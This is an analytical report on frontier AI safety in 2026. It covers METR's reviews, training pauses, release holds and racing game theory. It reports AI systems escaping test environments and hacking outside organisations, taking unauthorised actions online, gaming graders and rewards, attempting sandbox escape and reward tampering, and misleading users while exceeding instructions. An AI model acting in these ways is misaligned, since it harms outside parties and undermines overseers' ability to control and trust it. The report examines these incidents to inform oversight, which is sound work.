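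Jurkovic and colleagues also found the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. METR's agreement that the risk was low is the less important half of its finding.

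METR's criticism has also led Anthropic to revise its claims. METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report's argument about automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes, which METR assessed in an updated review. METR published its findings on 8 May, almost three months after Anthropic had made its judgment about Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered. A review published that late can't delay the model it is about, though it can improve the next assessment.

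### Evidence that readers can't check

METR had much deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, it examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

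METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe in general terms what was missing, and disclose that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. So METR found the private evidence more worrying than the public version in both of its autumn reviews.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Not wanting to speed up other companies is a reasonable safety argument, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. Only people who have seen the redacted pages can judge how much of it was necessary.

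Deeper access can make an evaluator's conclusions better informed but harder for anyone else to test, because they may rest on redacted information. This was less of a problem in a pilot study that METR ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, with exceptions noted in the text, its conclusions did not depend on additional redacted information.

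Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing for herself in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks it is a serious problem when outsiders can't see the basis for judgments about a model's safety. She argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on such judgments. She also worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it. Accountants can audit a company because their profession has agreed how to measure profit, but AI researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

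The new embedded team did not produce either of METR's autumn reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic announced the team, and McCandlish described the acceleration study as separate. The embedded evaluators' reports will show whether the October terms let readers see more of the evidence.

### Staff who quit and staff whom OpenAI fired

Employees can notice things an evaluator may miss, but their public statements often mix what they saw with what they expect. David Robinson's are the most useful recent statements. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in autumn 2026.

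According to thezvi, Robinson said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors or protecting the financial system. His account is first-hand but limited to the people he knew. OpenAI could easily rebut it by naming such employees. Instead, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and agreed that safety engineering from other industries had not taken root sufficiently. Because Achiam is still at the company, his agreement makes the claim considerably stronger.

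In Robinson's opinion, AI companies are not nearly careful enough and should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. He also thinks alignment needs new science before developers build much more capable models. His experience makes these views worth hearing, but working on safety reports does not by itself show how hard alignment will be. The lack of aviation experts also does not prove that executives ignored advice about a particular launch.

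In October, three researchers announced that OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI replied that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers can describe how the rules looked to them, but their claim that fear holds back safety work across the company is harder to establish, and colleagues may disagree.

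The two sides contradict each other on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the policy and saying what kind of information was involved, without revealing the information itself. A company must be able to punish leaks of dangerous or private material, but if staff can't tell which safety concerns they may discuss, some will keep quiet even about those the rules allow.

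Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and called for a pause in AI development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping control. In November, Coxon spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Leaving two months before a huge stock market debut may well have cost Coxon unvested shares, so the warning was probably sincere. However, it is mainly a prediction about future systems rather than an account of something Coxon observed at Anthropic.

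Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Having several sources makes this more believable, but they are anonymous and "culture" is hard to measure. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and people at the centre, which is too general to confirm or refute what the former staff described.

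Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further and told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. This second-hand report of other people's forecasts shows how far trust has fallen among some safety researchers, but it is not evidence about anything Anthropic did.

Staff silence is also poor evidence that a company has no problems. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. Anthropic's 2025 policy let employees report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint concerned that officer. In the policy, Anthropic also promised not to use contracts to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

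California's SB 53 now protects some of these employees. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and regularly tell their directors what they learn from it. They must not punish employees who manage the most serious risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager. The act does not protect employees who take the same concern to a journalist or post it online.

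## Recorded delays to training and release

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training and Anthropic postponed the start of its next model. Google and OpenAI also withheld new models from the public. Most of these delays lasted between 11 days and six weeks, and the companies continued other work throughout. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies. Outside evaluators have examined some of the incidents behind the delays, but none appears to have confirmed from a company's records what stopped and for how long.

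### Before 2026

Developers were holding back finished models years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months of 2019 and reported at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and probably lost the chance to release the first popular chatbot by waiting. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 after training ended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*.

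In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download and run. Altman wanted more safety tests because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, according to a TechCrunch story carried by the Greek site Liberal. OpenAI had already postponed the model once that summer, after its researchers achieved something Altman called unexpected. Earlier on the day of the second postponement, the Chinese developer Moonshot had released a free model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several programming tests. OpenAI may have wanted the time for safety, quality or both. It released its model on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

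### OpenAI's two stops to reinforcement learning

OpenAI first halted some work in July, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI shut down the service in which models ran code during training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

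The two-week stop to reinforcement learning on models meant for release was part of this longer disruption. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stated that the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

OpenAI's research was disrupted for longer than "two weeks". When the company announced the pause on 18 August, 29 days after it shut down the code service, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems. In an interview quoted in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026), OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

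OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. According to KTVU's list of events, it restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after disclosing the hold. OpenAI did not say when the run had been due to start, so the full delay is unknown.

The second stop came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using those models in-house. Both resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began about 20 September, several days before the public heard of it. It was shorter than August's but broader in one respect, because staff also could not use the models that help them do research. It presumably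 interrupted the largest run again, although coverage of the October restart does not mention that run separately.

After the July attack, OpenAI cut most of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for logging, measurement and checking identities. During the September pause, it set teams of agents to attack its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI had therefore resumed training in August on systems that were still unsafe, and two weeks had been too short to secure them.

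OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. This restriction may set it back more than the 11-day delay did, because models that can't go online during training have fewer chances to practise online tasks. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research reported in October could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

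### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and summer pause

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, describes three interruptions to the company's reinforcement learning. The earliest was in February, when staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to please its graders. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

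By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to complete. Training could presumably continue on existing tasks, so the freeze may have delayed Anthropic's progress by less than a month.

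The summer pause came after Claude broke into three organisations and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. For several weeks, Anthropic stopped using higher-risk tasks to train unreleased models. It also suspended outside hacking tests of those models and, briefly, its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some tasks were still on hold until staff could review them or monitoring software improved.

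The public learned of this pause when it was mostly over. It had lasted several weeks by 31 August, so it was probably under way on 14 August, when Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. That statement is consistent with the pause if Anthropic meant a complete halt. But people who compared OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's confidence that week did not know that Anthropic had probably stopped some training too.

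Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called the summer's pauses "a good first step" in an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents.

### Anthropic's postponed pre-training

Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month. It wanted stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and other intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

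On 30 November, Amodei announced that pre-training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the weights. WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

These may be two accounts of the same delay. Both concern the next frontier model and mention protecting its weights, and six weeks fits "more than a month". If so, pre-training will start at least six weeks late. If Anthropic had already waited more than a month before postponing the start again, the total delay is more than ten weeks. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the original start date.

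The prospectus is better evidence than an essay, because American securities law makes a company liable for materially false statements to investors. The prospectus establishes a delay, but not how much progress Anthropic lost.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before staff use a new frontier model to build its successor could slow the company very little if they can use the previous model in the meantime, or spend those two weeks on safety work they would have done anyway.

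| Delay | Trigger or stated reason | What stopped | What went on | Length | Known cost | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Model learning to please graders | Three days of training, discarded | Training from an earlier copy | Three days | The discarded work | Anthropic, in August |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks | Changes to the tasks | Probably training on existing tasks | About a month | No figure | Anthropic, in August |
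| OpenAI, July to August | Hugging Face attack; fears about Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller runs, tests, products | Two weeks | "Great cost", no figure | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | As above | The run | As above | At least 10 days, to 28 August | No figure | OpenAI; restart reported by KTVU |
| Anthropic, August | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Higher-risk training tasks and some hacking tests | Other reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | No figure | Anthropic |
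| OpenAI, September | Research model got online | Reinforcement learning and in-house use of frontier models | Security testing | 11 days | Large amounts of compute for security tests | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Risk of theft | Pre-training of a new frontier model | Not stated | More than a month | Possible lost revenue | Anthropic, in a legal filing |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Higher safety standard; no incident | Pre-training of the next model | Smaller in-house projects | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Amodei |
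| Anthropic's trial wait | Slowing recursive self-improvement | Use of a new model to build a better one | Safety and security research | 14 days per model | No figure | Amodei |

### Models that only some people could use

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a small number of trusted organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. The public had learned of the model in late March, when security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files online, including a draft announcement. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* questioned whether a few private organisations should hold such a powerful technology with only informal government involvement.

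In June, Anthropic released a safer model similar to Mythos Preview, with filters against hacking. Most customers had waited about two months for it. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The restrictions on Mythos Preview were still in place at the end of September.

A restricted model can still help its developer. Anthropic has used its models since Mythos Preview to search for weaknesses in its own training systems. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August Risk Report described another model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it intended only for internal use.

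On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts and, voluntarily, to the US government, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google wanted to prevent hackers from misusing the model and to collect testers' reactions. Early testers used it to find a flaw in hospital software that other advanced models had missed. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

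OpenAI called off the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs well. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on with tasks without checking with them, and used outside tools when that could be risky, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The company concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

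In one sense, this was the most expensive release decision of the year, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready for sale. It hoped to recover some of the expense by building later models on the same base. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra and got GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so they waited at most about six weeks longer for an improved model.

### Holds by the US government

In June 2026, the US government imposed two release decisions on AI companies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and withdrew them three days later to comply with export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. These dates come from a notice Anthropic wrote for Claude, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced.

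Anthropic objected that it had been open about the models' weaknesses. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's models hyped as scarily powerful apparently scared the government too much* reports that the company had warned at launch that determined users would still find ways past the safeguards, and that it aimed to make this slow and expensive enough to catch them. This was a reasonable technical point, but it did not address how much risk the government should accept.

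The dispute also affected other organizations. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government and called the harm to its business "existential". The National Security Agency, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access during the dispute.

Later that month, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, decided to hold back GPT-5.6 because of hacking risks, according to reports cited by Hashim. The delay also gave officials time to finish building their system for testing models. Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later and told the government that OpenAI did not want this arrangement in the long term.

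The government cut off paying customers' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for 19 days, longer than either of OpenAI's pauses in reinforcement learning. Anthropic could not decide when to restore access. Neither government hold appears to have stopped any training, since officials only limited who could use finished models. The companies' own pauses affected how soon they could build new ones.

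| Model | Who decided | Stated or reported reason | Who had access | Length | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Hacking abilities | Trusted organisations | From April; still restricted on 30 September | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Export controls; hacking risks | Nobody outside Anthropic, as far as is known | 19 days, to 1 July | Anthropic |
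| GPT-5.6 | White House | Hacking risks; unfinished test system | Customers approved one by one | A couple of weeks expected | Altman's memo, as reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Possible "Critical" hacking abilities | OpenAI and selected testers | 27 days from OpenAI's announcement to release | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Risk of misuse by hackers | Vetted experts and the US government | 13 days | Google |
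| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Misled users and exceeded instructions | OpenAI | Never released; successor in mid-November | OpenAI |

### Launches that went ahead

The companies kept releasing more capable models after their leaders called for a slowdown. Google opened Argon to the public 31 days after Amodei's first pacing essay, which Altman had supported. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 by 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week. These launches are weak evidence about the companies' intentions, because much of the work on the models was done before September. They do show that no company stopped selling more capable models while waiting for the others to agree.

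On 19 September, a week after Amodei's essay, The Straits Times published a Reuters report, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Three sources said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. The company was assessing the model's safety as part of the decision, and it declined to comment.

Reuters' figures help explain the pressure. Astra received about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expenses company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. OpenAI was still gaining customers only weeks after it paused some training, though the pause mainly affected later models.

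Anthropic also worried British officials by not letting the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute had run the test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved online, so Anthropic may have had security concerns. But the company had already announced that outside hacking tests were running again under new rules. Its decision removed an independent check just after its own precautions had failed.

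The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI staff had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may speed up tests that a computer can mark, but people still need time to find dangers that nobody has written a test for.

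Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* accused both companies of "paying lip service" to global limits while continuing their own development. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had already dismissed Anthropic's proposal for an international way to slow AI down, saying in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic's later delays count against the strongest version of that view, but Giansiracusa was right that the proposal did not slow the company's releases, since it put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on sale the same month.

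### Safety, security, compute or publicity

Security best explains OpenAI's two stops. Its agents had compromised its research systems, and any company would shut down systems that an intruder had broken into. A shortage of compute does not explain the August stop well, because OpenAI moved chips from Astra to other models and its total use barely changed. OpenAI also did not begin the stops for publicity, since each started before the public knew of the incident behind it, though later describing them as responsible pacing may still have been good advertising. Nolan observed that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety.

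Anthropic's rollback and freeze are even harder to explain as publicity, because the company kept quiet about them for months. It had an ordinary engineering reason to act, since broken tasks waste compute and make models worse, but one of its experiments also supports the safety explanation. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. Another AI simulated the results of every action, so the experiment can't show exactly what the model would do on real computers, but it suggests that faulty tasks can produce the kind of behaviour seen in July.

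Anthropic's postponement of pre-training is the hardest delay to explain. The prospectus cites theft, which Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons to prevent, and Amodei's essay also cites alignment. Publicity is another plausible motive, because Anthropic announced the delay alongside a proposal for new laws, 11 days after the protest outside its headquarters. Money or compute may also have been a factor. Reuters had reported in September that Anthropic was debating how to balance spending on new models against investors' wish for profits, and starting later postpones a very large expense. The safety explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic left the chips idle or gave them to safety teams than if it used them to serve more customers, but it has not published a breakdown of their use.

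Anthropic may have limited access to Mythos Preview partly because it was short of compute, since large models are expensive to run. But a compute shortage doesn't easily explain why Anthropic offered a filtered version to everyone in June and still restricted the original. Fear of misuse could explain both decisions. Google's restriction on Argon lasted 13 days, which was also too short for Google to have built much new computing capacity. However, the government's new vetting process may have influenced the timing, and telling customers that a model is too powerful for general release is a way to advertise it.

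OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because businesses don't want an assistant that lies about its work. The decision came in the week of a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, when releasing a model with known faults would have been especially embarrassing. Publicity alone is still an unlikely motive, because OpenAI could have earned similar praise by delaying the launch a few weeks, without giving up the product.

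### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei announced the delay, according to Nolan. They closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, according to WPXI. With about 17 billion shares outstanding, the day's gain of $14.57 a share added roughly $250 billion to the company's value, nearly four times its annualized revenue as of July.

The rise shows that investors did not punish Anthropic that day for announcing a safety delay. It is a prominent counterexample to some executives' claim that shareholders would never tolerate one. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or thought that stronger security would prevent a more expensive disaster. Many had probably also read about the earlier delay in the prospectus, so the share price already reflected part of the news.

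The rise can't show that investors reward safety. A six-week postponement is very unlikely to be worth $250 billion by itself, and more than half of the gain came after the opening, when traders had already had time to react to the essay. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but traders who believed them had a reason to buy unrelated to the delay. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, and prices often swing widely after a debut.

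A better test would compare several developers' share prices before and after delays, and subtract the overall market's movement. January may provide another data point. If Anthropic extends the postponement because its safety work is unfinished, investors will have to judge a longer delay with an uncertain end.

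## Why companies race and how they could slow down together

A company that slows down alone bears all the losses from the delay, while its competitors and the public share any gain in safety. A game between two companies shows how this can push both into a race neither wants. Each company chooses to be careful or to race, and the payoffs below are illustrative.

Leaving aside the risk of disaster, each company earns 3 if both are careful and 2 if both race, since racing is expensive and gives neither an advantage when both do it. If only one races, it takes most of the market and earns 5, while the careful company earns nothing. Racing also creates a risk of disaster, which brings both companies the same loss whoever causes it. The table subtracts two versions of that loss from these earnings.

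| Choices | Commercial payoff | Risk costs each company 1 if one races, 2 if both do | Risk costs each company 3 if one races, 4 if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | Racer 5, careful company 0 | Racer 4, careful company −1 | Racer 2, careful company −3 |
| Both race | 2 each | 0 each | −2 each |

With the smaller losses from risk, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies race and get 0, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

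With the larger costs, a company whose rival is careful does better by being careful too (3 instead of 2). But if the rival races, racing is still the lesser evil (−2 instead of −3). Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt. Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p:

value of being careful = 3p − 3(1 − p)

value of racing = 2p − 2(1 − p)

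Being careful is better only if p is above one half, so the outcome depends on trust and on whether each company can check what the other is doing.

Even with the larger danger, a company does worse by being careful alone, because joining a rival that is already racing adds only 1 to its loss from risk and gains it 2 in the market. If joining added more than 2 to that loss, the company would do better to stay careful. Developers who argue that stopping alone would achieve little are in effect claiming that one more racer adds little danger.

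Pachocki described the same dilemma from inside OpenAI. He does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for researchers collectively, at least in the short term. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

### A race between many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

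Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

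(s × e) ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is above 1, every team takes full precautions. When µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. When µ is 2, ability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. For that value, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

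| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster, and so does a technology in which skill counts for more than risk-taking. More teams usually raise the risk. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team's ability is known. When all abilities are public, the leader sets its precautions according to its lead over the second team. With enmity at 1, a leader that is only 0.25 ahead takes a quarter of the possible precautions and so runs a 75% chance of disaster.

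These results depend on the assumption that the race happens once, has a clear finish and gives the winner everything. In 2026, developers release new models every few months or weeks and can respond to one another, so the percentages are not a forecast. But the leader's problem is recognisable in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What makes cooperation easier

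Three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make companies more willing to be careful. They counted a company as cooperating if it kept its investment in safety at an acceptable level, so cooperating companies could still compete on everything else. Their general version of the two-company game yields five factors. A company is more likely to cooperate if:

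- it trusts its rival to do the same;
- it expects more from mutual care (the 3 in the table);
- it loses less when it is careful alone (the −1 or −3);
- it gains less by racing against a careful rival (the 4 or 2);
- it expects a worse result if both race (the 0 or −2).

Regulation, legal liability and customers who avoid unsafe products all change the payoffs from racing. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most plausible reason drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. AI companies face weaker pressure because customers can't easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

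They also compared two attempts at self-regulation. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One likely reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose penalties. AI companies' joint pledges have so far been more like the chemical programme.

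Askell and colleagues are more hopeful than Armstrong and colleagues, partly because real companies compete repeatedly. A company that cheats this year can expect its rivals to retaliate next year. But they warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once. If recursive self-improvement could give one company a decisive lead within months, that company would have much less reason to fear later retaliation, so cooperation may become harder when it is most valuable.

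They admit that their game is too simple. Real companies can be careful to different degrees, may neglect safety without intending to, and can disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. The argument also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but in some industries latecomers do better because they can learn from the leader.

Later work suggests that the length of the race matters too. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated developers who copy the more successful strategies. When a developer could reach supremacy soon, those who ignored safety tended to win, which left society worse off. In a longer race, the risk of setbacks and punishment mattered more, and under some conditions society gained from more risk-taking. They concluded that rules can do harm if regulators misjudge how long the race will last.

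The two older papers differ on openness because they consider different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when companies know each other's abilities, and so how close the race is. Askell and colleagues want companies to be transparent about their conduct, so that rivals can judge whether to trust them. An outside inspector could confirm that a developer is keeping its promises without revealing how good its next model is. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a delay or a new safeguard often hints at what the company has built.

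### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

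In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the clause reduces enmity. A company that would gladly help the winner has little reason to cut its own precautions to get ahead, and the leader can take its time if it knows its closest rival will stop competing.

The clause's weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to building AGI. Companies tend to think well of their safety work, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about its safety work. The clause also works best when one project is clearly ahead. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close together, so each could say that no rival was close enough to AGI to trigger such a promise. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause, although its leaders now think automated AI research may be near.

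### Anthropic's race to the top

In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". Under this strategy, Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and attracts staff and customers with responsible practices, which gives competitors a commercial reason to copy them.

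Competitors have copied some of Anthropic's commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. In September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would use embedded evaluators on the same day that Amodei committed Anthropic to them (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The timing strongly suggests that Altman was responding to Amodei. The frameworks are weaker evidence of copying, because METR had proposed the idea and governments were also asking for them.

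Anthropic's postponed pre-training and its 14-day wait were both fairly easy to copy. No competitor is known to have matched either by early December 2026, though they had only had a few days to do so. Companies can also follow when a competitor weakens a safety commitment, as Williams and Freund feared they would when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Critics say the strategy speeds up the race it is supposed to make safer. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best practices are inadequate, in which case the harm from the second race outweighs the benefit of the first. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still influence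 others, which weakens the case for leading.

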